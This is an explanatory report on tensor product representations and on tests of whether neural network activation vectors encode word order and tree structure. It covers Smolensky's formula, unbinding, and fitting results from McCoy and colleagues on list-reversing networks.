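# Implicit symbolic structure in neural network vectors: testing whether activations encode sequences and trees

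## Why vectors seem unable to hold sequences and trees

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units connected by weighted links. Each unit's activity is determined by a sum of the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its link. A learning procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs for its inputs. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that this basic idea has stayed the same since the field began. Size, training data and wiring have changed, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind current chatbots, can have billions or trillions of weights.

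An activation vector, or encoding, is a list of numbers that records the activity of a group of a network's units partway through its work. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven LLMs in which one such vector has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. The paper prints a shorter example of a vector that encodes a sentence, which begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763. No number in it visibly stands for a word, and nothing in it looks like word order.

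Linguists, logicians and programmers describe the same material very differently. They use symbols, which are discrete units, and they arrange those units in structures. The simplest structure is a sequence. Writing 4, 3, 7, 9, 6 is shorthand for a set of pairs: 4 is first, 3 is second, 7 is third, 9 is fourth and 6 is fifth. The digits are the fillers of the structure and the positions are its roles. A sentence has a structure of this kind too, but linguists usually draw it as a tree, because some words group together before they combine with the rest:

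```
         sentence
        /        \
   subject     predicate
      |         /     \
    cats     verb    object
               |        |
             chase     dogs
```

In "cats chase dogs", "chase" and "dogs" form a unit, which combines with "cats". The fillers are the three words, and the roles are subject, verb and object. Anyone who understands the sentence has to know which word has which role, because the roles determine who chases whom.

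### Where a network keeps its input

Many of the networks in this field have an encoder, which turns the input into one or more vectors, and a decoder, which produces the output from those vectors. McCoy and colleagues use list reversal as their running example, in which the network receives Q M Z and has to return Z M Q. They trained ten copies of such a network, and all ten reached 100% accuracy on lists that were not in the training data. The decoder never receives the input letters, so the vector must contain whatever the decoder needs to write Z M Q, including which letter was where.

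Networks differ in how they fill that vector and in how many vectors they have. A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time, updating a single internal state as it goes. The state after the last element serves as the encoding of the whole input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) stresses that this state is the only information the encoder and decoder share. This is a handicap for long inputs, which is why the overview *Recurrent Neural Networks (RNNs)* (2019) describes the vector as a bottleneck. A multi-layer perceptron processes the whole input at once through a stack of layers. In the experiments of McCoy and colleagues, it also produces one vector of fixed size for the whole list.

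In a Transformer, the design underlying most LLMs, the encoder instead produces one vector for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). A mechanism called attention passes information between these vectors, and the decoder can use all of them. For a short list of letters, each vector may then need to encode only the letter at its own position, which would reveal little about how a Transformer packs several things into one vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore also built a "bottleneck Transformer", whose decoder can use only the vector at the first position.

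An LLM has many layers, and each layer produces one vector per token. For the input "Dogs jump." a layer typically produces three vectors, one for each word and one for the full stop. In the LLMs studied here, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the full stop's vector is the first that could hold the entire sentence.

A vector can have ample space for a sentence without our knowing how the sentence is laid out in it. A vector of 2,048 numbers, at 16 bits each, has 32,768 bits. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that this is enough in theory for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. In its experiments, an optimisation procedure found an input vector from which a language model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. An LLM need not produce anything like these optimised vectors when it reads a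 text in the ordinary way. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), points out that the result also leaves open how the model reproduces the tokens.

### What addition loses

The most widely used idea about the layout is the linear representation hypothesis, which comes first among the core hypotheses in the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In its simple additive form, every concept has a vector of its own, and the network's activation vector is the sum of the vectors for whatever concepts are present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as

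h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is the activation vector and c₁ to cₙ are the concept vectors. Some versions multiply each concept vector by a weight for how strongly the concept is present. The idea has a good record. In one well-known case, which McCoy and colleagues cite, researchers located a component of a network's vectors that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it the network fixated on the bridge.

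McCoy and colleagues illustrate the sum with two numbers per word. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. We can extend their example with made-up vectors for two more words, [1.5, 0.9] for "cats" and [−0.5, 1.2] for "chase".

cats + chase + dogs = [1.5, 0.9] + [−0.5, 1.2] + [2.0, −0.3] = [3.0, 1.8]

dogs + chase + cats = [2.0, −0.3] + [−0.5, 1.2] + [1.5, 0.9] = [3.0, 1.8]

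The two sentences mean different things but have the same encoding. Longer vectors or better-chosen numbers do not help, because a sum never depends on the order of its terms. A decoder that receives [3.0, 1.8] cannot determine which sentence produced it.

The same problem arises outside language. Order matters in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P". In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) describe a scene with a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same sum whether the duck is on the capybara or the capybara is on the duck. They grant that sums represent unordered sets well, and for many purposes a set is enough.

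Reversing a list requires more than knowing which numbers it contains. Zhang and McCoy use the example of 2, 1, 7, which a network must turn into 7, 1, 2. The list 2, 7, 1 must instead become 1, 7, 2. If the network encoded each list as a bag of numbers, a plain sum that ignores order, it would give both lists the same answer and get at least one wrong. Trained networks reverse practically all such lists correctly, so their accuracy alone shows that they cannot be relying on plain sums.

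Cognitive scientists call the general difficulty the binding problem. They ask how a network, usually the brain, ties together pieces of information that belong together, such as a word and its position. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) adds the condition that the parts must remain intact as constituents when combined. Giving "cats chase dogs" its own vector is not enough if "cats" can no longer be found in it.

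### A separate vector for every pair

An easy way to remove the ambiguity while keeping the additive picture is to treat each concept as a word in a particular position, rather than a word alone. "Cats chase dogs" then becomes the sum of three vectors, for cats-as-subject, chase-as-verb and dogs-as-object. "Dogs chase cats" has a different sum because it contains dogs-as-subject and cats-as-object.

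The scheme needs a separate vector for each letter in each position. For lists of up to six letters, that is 26 × 6 = 156 vectors, whereas separate sets of letter vectors and position vectors would total 32. A small network could handle 156, but a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens with only fifty positions would require more than six million. Fifty is also low for natural language, where a noun inside a relative clause that modifies the object has its own position. Zhang and McCoy call the required number of concepts "hopelessly large".

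This argument is weaker than it looks because, as Wattenberg and Viégas explain, a vector space can hold more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once and their vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. A large stock of concepts is therefore possible in principle, and McCoy and colleagues say only that LLMs are "unlikely" to work this way. Learning so many vectors independently of one another is probably harder than fitting them into the space.

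The scheme has a second defect, which seems more serious. If every pair has an independent vector, cats-as-subject is no closer to cats-as-object than to chase-as-verb, so the vectors don't reflect that the first two both involve cats. A network trained on "cats" only as a subject would have no vector for cats-as-object, and no way to derive one from what it had learned about cats and about grammatical objects.

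Wattenberg and Viégas explain why listing the vectors inside a network would not show whether it uses a general rule for position or stores a separate vector for each word in each position. Suppose the network multiplies whatever stands in second place by a fixed matrix A before adding it. A concept with the vector v then also appears as Av. An algorithm that searches for recurring vectors will list v and Av as two separate entries, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. The list would therefore contain word-in-position vectors under either account, and the accounts differ only in whether a rule connects them.

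### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that such a rule exists and that training produces it without anyone designing it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks have no explicit symbolic structure but may represent it implicitly in their vectors. If so, each filler and each role should have its own vector, and a fixed formula for combining these vectors should closely approximate the activation vector the network computes. Their formula, the tensor product representation, multiplies each filler vector by its role vector and adds the results, so the sum preserves the order.

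In the earlier *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues limit the prediction to networks trained on symbolic tasks. Their example is a network that copies sequences of digits with over 99% accuracy. This limit is useful because a network does not need to encode order if its task never depends on it.

The hypothesis could well be false. The architecture of these networks does not force their vectors to fit such a formula, and the networks are flexible enough to compute many things that do not fit it. The hypothesis also describes only the finished vectors, not how a network produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not suppose that the network literally multiplies filler vectors with role vectors. Whether the hypothesis is true has some bearing on an old dispute in cognitive science over whether thought requires symbols.

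### Presence, form and use

Three questions about information in a network are easily confused: whether it is there, what form it takes, and whether the network uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review covering neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, uses examples to separate them. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much further processing before anything can act on it. A state may also hold relevant information in a convenient form while the rest of the system ignores it.

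For LLMs, the presence of word-order information in a vector is nearly trivial. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard Transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" therefore get different vectors, and the same proof shows that this holds even in an untrained network with random weights. A scheme that assigned every sentence an arbitrary list of numbers would also pass this test, despite having no structure.

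Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the sentence by trying candidate tokens one position at a time, and it needs the vectors at all positions. They guarantee that the last vector alone is enough in principle, but give no efficient way to recover the sentence from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having a single right answer that is hard to compute.

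Zhang and McCoy distinguish which concepts a network encodes from how it encodes them, and the tensor product hypothesis is about how. They chose inputs that leave little doubt about which concepts are encoded: sequences of exactly six numbers, and sentences with a fixed subject, verb and object. If a formula then fails to fit, the formula is probably wrong, rather than the guess about which concepts are encoded.

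Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property out of activation vectors. A probe's success shows that the property can be read from the vectors, but showing that the network uses it requires different evidence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined both questions in image-processing Transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet swapping in vectors from another image no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing whether a network uses some information by removing or changing it and seeing whether the later computation changes as expected.

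A network has compositional representations if a general rule determines its vector for a whole from the vectors for the parts and their positions. Compositional behaviour concerns the network's outputs, especially whether they are correct for new combinations of familiar parts. McCoy and colleagues argue that a network can have compositional representations without behaving compositionally.

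## How tensor products write a sequence or a tree as one vector

The tensor product representation (TPR) is much older than the networks that researchers now analyse with it. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, introduced it in a conference paper, *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), and developed it at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He meant it as a way of designing networks. In 1990 he thought the available learning methods were too weak for a network to find its own way of representing language. He added that even if a network did so one day, someone would still have to explain how the representation worked, and he expected the explanation to need this kind of analysis.

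Smolensky's example of common practice at the time was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. It received seven letters at once and had a separate group of input units for each position, so the group in which a letter appeared indicated its position. He found such fixed slots unnatural in a neural network. He wanted positions to be patterns of activity, as fillers could be, so that every unit could help encode every part of the structure.

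### Multiplying each word by its position

In a TPR every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The outer product of the two, written f ⊗ r, is a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. (For two vectors, "tensor product" means the same thing.) This table encodes the filler in that role, and the TPR of a whole structure is the sum of the tables for all its filler-role pairs:

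T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

For example, let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). We leave out the verb for now because it is the same in both sentences. The table for a filler and a role has one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role.

```
                   cats as subject     dogs as object      sum
cats chase dogs:        1  0                0  0           1  0
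                        0  0        +       1  1      =    1  1

                   dogs as subject     cats as object      sum
dogs chase cats:        0  0                1  1           1  1
                        1  0        +       0  0      =    1  0
```

The two sentences contain the same words and roles, but their matrices differ. Adding the role vectors to the word vectors would give both sentences the same vector, because cats + subject + dogs + object is (3, 2) whichever animal is the subject. Multiplying each word vector by its role vector before summing preserves which word has which role.

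If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the matrix would contain the subject's vector and the second column the object's. NETtalk uses this arrangement, and Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier ways of putting structured data into a network are special cases of this sort. With the role vectors used here, the first column of "cats chase dogs" is (1, 1), the sum of both words' vectors, so the words share some of the same numbers.

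The formula lets anyone who has the vectors for "cats" and "object" compute cats-as-object, which isn't possible when every pair has an unrelated vector. The similarity of two pairs also follows from their parts. A common measure of similarity is the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors or tables and adds up the results. The inner product of two filler-role pairs equals the inner product of their fillers times the inner product of their roles. Cats-as-subject and cats-as-object therefore have an inner product of 1 × 1 = 1. If the role vectors were at right angles, it would be 0, and the two pairs would be related only through the filler they share.

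### Recovering the words

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. It needs an unbinding vector u for each role, whose inner product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. In the example, u_subject = (1, −1) and u_object = (0, 1) meet these conditions. Multiplying the matrix by one of them, row by row, gives back a word:

```
cats chase dogs, subject:  (1·1 + 0·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0) = cats
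cats chase dogs, object:   (1·0 + 0·1,    1·0 + 1·1)    = (0, 1) = dogs
dogs chase cats, subject:  (1·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 0·(−1)) = (0, 1) = dogs
dogs chase cats, object:   (1·0 + 1·1,    1·0 + 0·1)    = (1, 0) = cats
```

This works because multiplying T by u gives Σᵢ fᵢ (rᵢ · u), in which every filler but one is multiplied by 0.

Unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy note that this is very likely as long as there are no more roles than numbers in each role vector. Adding the verb back breaks the condition, because three roles need vectors of at least three numbers and these have only two. If verb = (0, 1), for example, then object = subject + verb, so "dogs" as object has the same matrix as "dogs" as subject and verb at once. The subject also no longer has an unbinding vector. Such a vector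 would need an inner product of 1 with subject and 0 with verb, so its inner product with object would be 1, when it should be 0.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) saw the effect of this condition in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, when they fitted TPRs to a recurrent network that reversed sequences of up to six digits. The fit improved with each dimension they added to the role vectors, up to six, then levelled off.

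Unbinding can still work when there are too many roles. Smolensky argued that a network of fixed size can represent structures of any size, with accuracy declining gradually as they outgrow its capacity. *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme* (Haley and Smolensky, 2020) measures how far this holds for a simple approximate method, which unbinds with the role vectors themselves. In the example, we first scale the object's role vector to length 1, which makes it about (0.71, 0.71). Unbinding the subject of "cats chase dogs" with (1, 0) then gives (1, 0.71), or cats plus 0.71 of dogs. Haley and Smolensky call the unwanted part an intrusion, and its size is the inner product of the two role vectors. The intrusion does no harm here, because the method's last step is to choose the closest known filler, and (1, 0.71) is closer to cats than to dogs.

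Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so their intrusions are small. In simulations with random fillers and random roles, Haley and Smolensky found that the method generally made errors in less than 1% of cases when the number of pairs was less than twice the length of the role vectors. They report about the same ratio for sentences of up to 50 words from a news corpus, with role vectors of 25 numbers. Intrusions from many different fillers tend to cancel out. The worst case is a structure in which one role has one filler and all the others share a second filler, because the intrusions then all add up in the same direction. Even in that case, they proved an upper bound on the error that falls exponentially as the role vectors grow longer.

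### Trees

A tree needs no new formula, only different roles. The simplest choice is one role for every path from the root:

```
       •
      / \
   cats   •
         / \
     chase   dogs
```

In the tree (cats (chase dogs)), each word's role is its path from the root, where L is a step to the left and R is a step to the right. "Cats" has the role L, "chase" has RL and "dogs" has RR. Each path has its own role vector, unrelated to the others, and the encoding of the tree is cats ⊗ r_L + chase ⊗ r_RL + dogs ⊗ r_RR.

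Another way is to build all the path roles out of two vectors, r_L for "left child" and r_R for "right child". Smolensky's scheme allows this because a finished TPR can itself serve as a filler. The phrase "chase dogs" comes first:

P = chase ⊗ r_L + dogs ⊗ r_R

The whole sentence then has "cats" as its left child and P as its right child:

S = cats ⊗ r_L + P ⊗ r_R = cats ⊗ r_L + chase ⊗ r_L ⊗ r_R + dogs ⊗ r_R ⊗ r_R

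The role of "chase" is now r_L ⊗ r_R, the left child of the right child. Unbinding the right child of S returns the phrase P, and unbinding P returns its words. P has the same internal encoding wherever it occurs in a larger tree.

The encoding grows quickly as the tree gets deeper. If every vector has two numbers, cats ⊗ r_L is a table of 4 numbers, but the terms for "chase" and "dogs" have a second role factor and fill a block of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Blocks of different shapes have to be stored separately, so the sentence takes up 12 numbers. In the longer sentence "mice know cats chase dogs", each new word branches off to the left, which moves "dogs" from the second level to the fourth. This adds blocks of 16 and 32 numbers, so two extra words bring the total to 60, five times as many as before. The encoding now has room for 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 positions, and the sentence uses five of them.

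Giving each path its own vector saves no space if unbinding has to be exact. Thirty possible positions need thirty independent role vectors, each at least thirty numbers long, so with two numbers per filler the total is again 60. Haley and Smolensky explain that, in general, the size of an exact encoding is proportional to k^δ for a tree with k branches at each node and depth δ. A tree drawn on paper, by contrast, takes up space only for the nodes it has.

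Haley and Smolensky proposed giving up exact unbinding so that the vector's size depends on the number of filled positions. Random role vectors would achieve this, but there are practically endless possible positions, too many to store a vector for each. Their method, Cryptographic Role Embedding, instead computes role vectors as needed. It writes the path between a node and the root as a string of bits and applies a cryptographic hash function, a fixed procedure whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. It then converts the output into normally distributed numbers and scales the vector to length 1. On parsed English sentences, 30,000 dimensions were enough to recover the trees with an error below 1%. Exact recovery would have required 8.6 × 10⁵⁷ dimensions.

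A drawback of hashing is that it gives related positions unrelated vectors. The internal encoding of a phrase such as "chase dogs" then changes with its place in the tree, and a decoder has to look up the words one by one.

### Allowing for the network's own coordinates

A trained network has no reason to lay out its numbers in the order of this table. Researchers therefore fit a linearly transformed TPR:

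h = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Writing the table's rows one after another flattens it into a single vector, so "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by the matrix W gives weighted sums of its numbers, and the same vector b is then added to every encoding.

One reason to use W is that it lets researchers choose any size for the filler and role vectors. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a network whose vectors have 127 numbers. Without W, the table would need exactly 127 numbers, and since 127 is prime, either the filler vectors or the role vectors would have only one number each. In the same paper's experiments on letter sequences, fillers and roles have 20 numbers each, which gives a table of 400 numbers that W reduces to the network's 64.

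The other reason is that two sets of vectors can have the same arrangement in different coordinates. McCoy and colleagues compare this to heights in metres and in feet, which differ by a constant factor but carry the same information. Two sets can also list their numbers in a different order, or one can be a rotated or stretched copy of the other. To see what stays the same after such changes, let A = 1 and B = 2, and encode a pair of letters as the two numbers. Multiplying by a matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) turns the points by 45 degrees and stretches them, and adding b = (0.5, −2) shifts them.

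| Letters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (1, 1) | (2.5, −2) |
| A B | (1, 2) | (3.5, −1) |
| B A | (2, 1) | (3.5, −3) |
| B B | (2, 2) | (4.5, −2) |

In the last column, the letters are mixed across the numbers, so no single number stands for a letter. But changing the second letter from A to B still adds (1, 1), whatever the first letter is. The next layer of a network can easily undo this mixing, since its weights also compute weighted sums.

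W does more than adjust the size. McCoy and colleagues (2018) fitted the reversing network's 60-number vectors with fillers of 3 numbers and roles of 20, so the sizes matched without W. When they gave the fitted vectors to the network's decoder, it produced the right sequence for 82% of the inputs with W and 0.1% without it.

This freedom lets the transformed formula cover even encodings that have lost word order altogether. In the example with cats and dogs, a W that keeps only the first column of the matrix gives (1, 1) for both sentences, which is the sum of the two words. A good fit is therefore evidence of order only if the fit gets worse when all the words share one role.

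W can shrink the table without losing information. Zhang and McCoy studied networks with 256-number vectors using TPRs of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. To unbind a filler from the network's own vector, they subtracted b, applied an approximate inverse of W and multiplied the recovered table by the unbinding vector. This often worked. They offer no principled explanation, but suspect that the TPRs occupy only part of the 4,096-dimensional space. The size of the task supports this suspicion, because 20 possible numbers in 6 positions give only 120 filler-role pairs. All the TPRs therefore lie in a space of at most 120 dimensions, which a 256-number vector can represent in full.

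Inverting W is still sensitive to small errors. In an early test, Zhang and McCoy made the network's vector and the TPR both 400-dimensional, so that W could in principle have an exact inverse. The inverse recovered the original TPRs from TPRs transformed by W, but not from the network's vectors, even though the two kinds of vector were closely correlated. W shrank many directions almost to zero, so its inverse magnified small errors along them. Zhang and McCoy had to damp those directions and tune the amount of damping to recover usable TPRs from the network's vectors.

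### The same swap gives the same shift

The formula makes a prediction about pairs of inputs that differ in one filler. Replace f by f′ in role r and leave everything else alone. All the other pairs cancel when we subtract one encoding from the other, and so does b:

h′ − h = W(f′ ⊗ r) − W(f ⊗ r) = W((f′ − f) ⊗ r)

Nothing on the right depends on the rest of the input, so the shift has to be the same in every context. Zhang and McCoy use lists of numbers to illustrate this. Changing the second number from 1 to 5 gives

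h(2,5,7) − h(2,1,7) = W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂) = h(3,5,0) − h(3,1,0)

and moving one term across gives an additive analogy:

h(2,1,7) − h(3,1,0) + h(3,5,0) = h(2,5,7)

This has the same form as the well-known word-vector analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen. Here the relation follows from the formula, and it is exact if the formula is exact.

When the inputs differ in length, the role scheme determines which analogies hold. In *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks*, McCoy and colleagues compare this to numerals. We count places in a whole number from the right, so 462 − 62 = 439 − 39, because each side leaves a 4 in the hundreds place. We count digits after a decimal point from the left, so .462 − .62 does not equal .439 − .39. An analogy between lists such as 4,6,2 and 6,2 can therefore distinguish a network that encodes positions relative to the end of the list from one that encodes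 them relative to the beginning.

The prediction is strict because the formula determines the vectors for all of the roughly 309 million six-letter lists from 156 letter-in-position vectors and one constant. A network in which a letter's effect depended on its neighbours would violate this prediction, unless the role scheme itself included the neighbours.

However, analogies of this kind test only the addition. These equations would all still hold if each of the 156 pairs had its own unrelated vector, because the other pairs would still cancel. The multiplication also requires that the shift from cats to dogs as subject and the shift from cats to dogs as object both derive from the same difference, dogs − cats.

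Even that demand can disappear in the transformed version. If each of the 26 letters has a vector with a single 1 in its own place, and each of the 6 positions does too, then each letter-position pair has its own cell in the table, and W can assign any vector to each cell. McCoy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a fitted TPR can end up in a degenerate state like this, where it merely stores the pairs. To rule that out, they also test the fitted formula on pairs they left out of the fitting.

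### Other schemes inside the same formula

Smolensky's is one of several proposals for putting symbolic structures into vectors, a family often called vector symbolic architectures. Most of the others avoid the growth in size by binding a filler and a role into a vector no longer than either of them. In holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate proposed in the 1990s, the binding operation is circular convolution. For a filler (f₁, f₂) and a role (r₁, r₂) it gives

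(f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁)

All four products in this expression are cells of the outer product, and convolution adds them in pairs. Multiplying the flattened table by the matrix W with rows (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) gives the same result. The result is (2, 1) for "cats chase dogs" and (1, 2) for "dogs chase cats", so two numbers are enough to tell these sentences apart. Multiplying a filler and a role element by element is simpler, since it keeps only the cells f₁r₁ and f₂r₂.

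McCoy and colleagues state that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the linearly transformed TPR. Haley and Smolensky qualify this for the early schemes they list, because some of them also apply a nonlinear squashing function to each number, which no matrix can reproduce.

A good fit therefore cannot show which member of the family a network uses. A network that bound words to positions by circular convolution would pass the test just as well as one that used the full outer product. McCoy and colleagues accept this and say they are committed only to what the family has in common, that vectors combine fillers with roles by multiplication and then add up the results. This breadth is useful for a first test because the method will not miss a network merely because it uses a different member of the family.

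The 2018 paper tried to fit the narrower schemes directly to the network that reversed digits. With filler and role vectors of 20 numbers, the tensor product fit well, but circular convolution and number-by-number multiplication did not. With 60 numbers, number-by-number multiplication did about as well as the tensor product. Circular convolution succeeded with roles that count from the end of the list but failed with roles that count from both ends, even though both kinds of role are equally viable for this network according to the paper.

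## Fitting the formula to a trained network

To test whether a network's vectors follow the formula, researchers train the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's encodings. They then replace the network's encoder with the fitted formula and check whether the decoder still gives the right answers.

The method has had three names. McCoy and colleagues introduced it as the Tensor Product Decomposition Network (TPDN) in a 2018 paper on recurrent networks, published at a conference in 2019. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2020) kept that name in *Tensor Product Decomposition Networks*. In 2026 McCoy and colleagues renamed the method DISCOVER, for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations", while Zhang and McCoy call the fitted model a Tensor Product Encoder. This report uses DISCOVER for all three, since the procedure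 is essentially the same.

### The procedure

1. Train the target network on its task, then freeze it so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run the network on many inputs and record its encoding of each one.
3. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every filler, and rewrite each input as a set of filler-role pairs.
4. Start with arbitrary numbers for the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b. Compute the formula's vectors for a batch of inputs, measure their distance from the recorded encodings, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce it. Repeat with further batches until the distance stops shrinking.
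5. Compute the formula's vectors for inputs that played no part in the fitting, and give these vectors to the network's own decoder. The share of inputs for which the decoder produces the right output is the substitution accuracy.

The distance in step 4 is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between numbers in the same position. If the network's vector is (0.3, −0.5) and the formula gives (0.1, −0.4), the differences are 0.2 and −0.1, their squares are 0.04 and 0.01, and the error is 0.025.

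The researcher supplies the inputs, the recorded encodings, the role scheme, and the lengths of the filler and role vectors. The fitting procedure then finds the values of those vectors and of W and b. Each filler, such as Q, must have the same vector wherever it occurs, each role must have the same vector whatever fills it, and W and b must be the same for every input.

When McCoy and colleagues turned from digits to English sentences, the formula fit poorly when they learned a vector for every word from scratch. Instead, they took the word vectors that each sentence model already used and learned only a matrix to transform them.

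Neither the decoder nor the formula is trained further in step 5. With more training, the decoder might learn to decode the formula's vectors even if they were nothing like the original encodings, so its success would reveal little about those encodings.

### Role schemes

The fillers of a list are simply its letters. The roles are harder to choose, because there are several reasonable ways to describe where a letter stands. McCoy and colleagues tried five of them on lists of up to six letters, and illustrate them with the list Q M Z C:

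| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth-to-last | third-to-last | second-to-last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Wickelroles | #_M | Q_Z | M_C | Z_# | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

A bidirectional role gives the number of letters to the left and the number to the right, so M has the role (1, 2). The two numbers add up to one less than the length of the list, so each length has its own set of roles. A list has as many roles as letters, which makes 21 roles in all for lists of one to six letters. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that people also encode the positions of letters in both directions when they spell words.

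If all lists had the same length, the first three schemes would be equivalent. In a four-letter list, "second", "third-to-last" and (1, 2) all name the same position. The schemes differ when the length varies. M is second in both Q M Z C and Q M Z, but it is third-to-last in the longer list and second-to-last in the shorter one. Zhang and McCoy's lists all contain exactly six numbers, so their fits cannot show whether a network counts from the left or from the right.

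Wickelroles are named after Wayne Wickelgren, who proposed this kind of coding in 1969. A letter's role consists of its two neighbours, with # for the edge of the list, so Q_Z means "between Q and Z". Each neighbour can be any of 26 letters or the edge, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 roles. David Rumelhart and James McClelland used the scheme in 1986 in an influential network that learned the English past tense. The scheme does not record position, and some different lists, such as A A B A A A and A A A B A A, have the same letter-role pairs.

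The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role r, which then factors out of the sum:

Q ⊗ r + M ⊗ r + Z ⊗ r + C ⊗ r = (Q + M + Z + C) ⊗ r

What remains is a plain sum of letters, which loses their order. This scheme serves as the null hypothesis.

McCoy and colleagues tested a sixth scheme in 2018, in which a digit's role is its path from the root of a tree. Digits have no grammar to supply a tree, so the paper builds one with a fixed rule. The rule takes the smallest digit, leaving aside the last one in the list, and joins it to its right-hand neighbour. The neighbour's value then stands for the pair, and the rule starts again. If digits tie for smallest, it takes the leftmost. For 3, 1, 1, 6 it first joins the two 1s, then joins that pair to the 6, and finally joins the 3 to everything else:

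```
      •
     / \
    3   •
       / \
      •   6
     / \
    1   1
```

The 3 has the role L, the two 1s have RLL and RLR, and the 6 has RR. A digit's role in this scheme depends on the values of the other digits. In the sequence 3, 9, 1, 1, the rule joins 3 to 9 and 1 to 1, so the 3 has the role LL although it is still the first of four digits.

### A network that reverses lists

McCoy and colleagues' list-reversing network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its state each new letter overwrites. The encoder reads Q M Z C and ends in a state of 64 numbers. From this vector, the decoder should write C Z M Q and an end marker. An answer with any wrong letter counts as wrong.

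McCoy and colleagues generated 57,000 different lists and used 50,000 to train the network, 2,000 to monitor training, and 5,000 for the final test. They split the lists the same way to fit the formula, so the test lists were new to both the network and the formula. They fitted all five role schemes to each of the ten copies of the network, which differ only in their random starting weights.

For Q M Z C, the fitted formula adds four 20 × 20 tables of numbers, one for each letter in its role. W and b turn the flattened sum into 64 numbers, which the decoder receives in place of the encoder's final state.

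With bidirectional roles, the formula has 26,604 parameters to fit: 26 × 20 = 520 for the letters, 21 × 20 = 420 for the roles, 64 × 400 = 25,600 for W and 64 for b. They are fitted to 50,000 training encodings of 64 numbers each, or 3.2 million numbers in total. The 21 role vectors cannot all be linearly independent because each has only 20 numbers, but any one list uses at most six of them, and those six can be linearly independent.

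The bidirectional fit was almost perfect. The decoder gave the right answer for at least 99.98% of the test lists in every one of the ten copies, which means at most one error in 5,000. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right and bag-of-words roles did poorly. The 2018 paper gives exact figures for its digit-reversing network, which is also a GRU. They are averages over five copies:

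| Role scheme | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 99.5% |
| Right-to-left | 98.6% |
| Tree positions | 20.4% |
| Wickelroles | 17.7% |
| Left-to-right | 6.2% |
| Bag-of-words | 0.2% |

### Why counting from the end works

This order is unsurprising because the task requires the decoder to output the list in reverse, starting with the last letter. If the encoding binds letters to right-to-left roles, the role the decoder needs at a given step does not depend on the length of the list. With left-to-right roles, its first step would need the third letter of Q M Z but the fourth letter of Q M Z C, so it would have to take the length into account before producing any output.

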